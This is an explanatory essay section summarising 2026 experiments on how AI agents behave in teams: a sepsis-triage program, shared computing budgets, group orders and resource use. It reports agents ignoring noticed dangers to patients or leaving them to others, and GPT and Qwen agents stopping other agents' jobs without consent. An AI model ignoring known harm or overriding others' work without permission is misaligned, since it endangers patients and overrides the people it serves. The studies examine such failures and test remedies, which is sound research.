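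### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

Two experiments from 2026 tested how the organisation of AI agents affects what they do. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model and had the same goal.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost within $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The budget therefore covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, although 28 had sepsis, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

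The teams chose less safety than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's, or about 17 fewer of the 28 patients. Team members tested the complete program less often, and when they noticed a danger they were more likely to ignore it or leave it to others. Across the models, the single agent's average advantage was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This supports the explanation that responsibility was diffused across the team, though the researchers did not assign these behaviours at random.

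The most reliable remedy for the gap was to name one of the eight programmers as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, and have the manager write a safety specification for the whole team. Telling all eight that each was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, nor did having them review one another's work. The results were less clear in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

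*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent. In 77 scenarios, the agents managed a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. On average, the teams did worse in all four settings. When researchers shared a computing budget, teams using Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, while the single agent achieved 64 percent. Many agents in large teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen.

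The best remedy depended on the setting. A team lead helped agents share the computing budget, but giving a lead sole control of the checkout did almost nothing to improve group orders, which usually failed because an agent placed the order before reading the others' messages. When the researchers blocked checkout until the agent had read them, Opus 5 honoured the request at issue in 73 percent of previously failed runs, compared with 46 percent when they simply reran the task.

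A third experiment shows more clearly that a group can do better with almost no change in its members' average behaviour. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents tried to complete eight jobs. Researchers gave the agents in each group either the same number or a different number each. With a model called Sol, agents requested the main resource almost equally often, 160 and 158 times out of 216. But nine of the groups with different numbers completed all eight jobs, and none of the groups with a common number did. The difference arose because the groups with different numbers had a more even spread of requests among them.

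### From AI agents to human institutions

These results apply most directly to companies that use teams of AI agents, and such teams may become common. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some institutions will become mixtures of people and AI and others will consist only of agents. An inspector who tested one agent at a time would miss much of the danger. Testing individual models is still useful. In the computing-budget scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or cut back other agents' jobs without consent, while Claude Opus 5 never did.

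The results are weaker evidence about human organisations. The agents had no careers or salaries to protect, and those in each of Srinivasan's teams were copies of one model, so they may have shared blind spots. Older research on people is consistent with the results, including the studies of bystanders and of the *Challenger* disaster that Srinivasan and colleagues cite. But giving someone a title is not enough, as the distracted operator of Uber's test car showed. A human safety lead would need time, information and the power to delay a release, and would still work for a company whose rivals might release first.

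Competing companies cannot simply appoint a lead. Paliskara and colleagues warn that agents who meet without a common organiser cannot always use this remedy. The nearest equivalent to a lead is a government for companies and a treaty for governments.

### How the measures fit together

Model rules and structural measures mostly complement each other. A limit on competition needs a trigger that a regulator can observe, and a model's capabilities or training provide one. Pacing can also give society time to adapt, a reason Altman gave for it in a podcast interview that Axios quotes. A safety lead with real authority makes a company more likely to act on a bad test result before release.

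The measures can still interfere with each other. Strict controls on how much information about viruses a model contains may hinder terrorists, but Bernardi and colleagues point out that they may also hinder scientists who fight disease. The measures also compete for money, expert staff and legislators' time. The pacing proposals deal with only one structural cause, the race between developers. A 90-day wait would delay the tools that employers use to automate work, but each employer would have the same reason to use them when they arrived.
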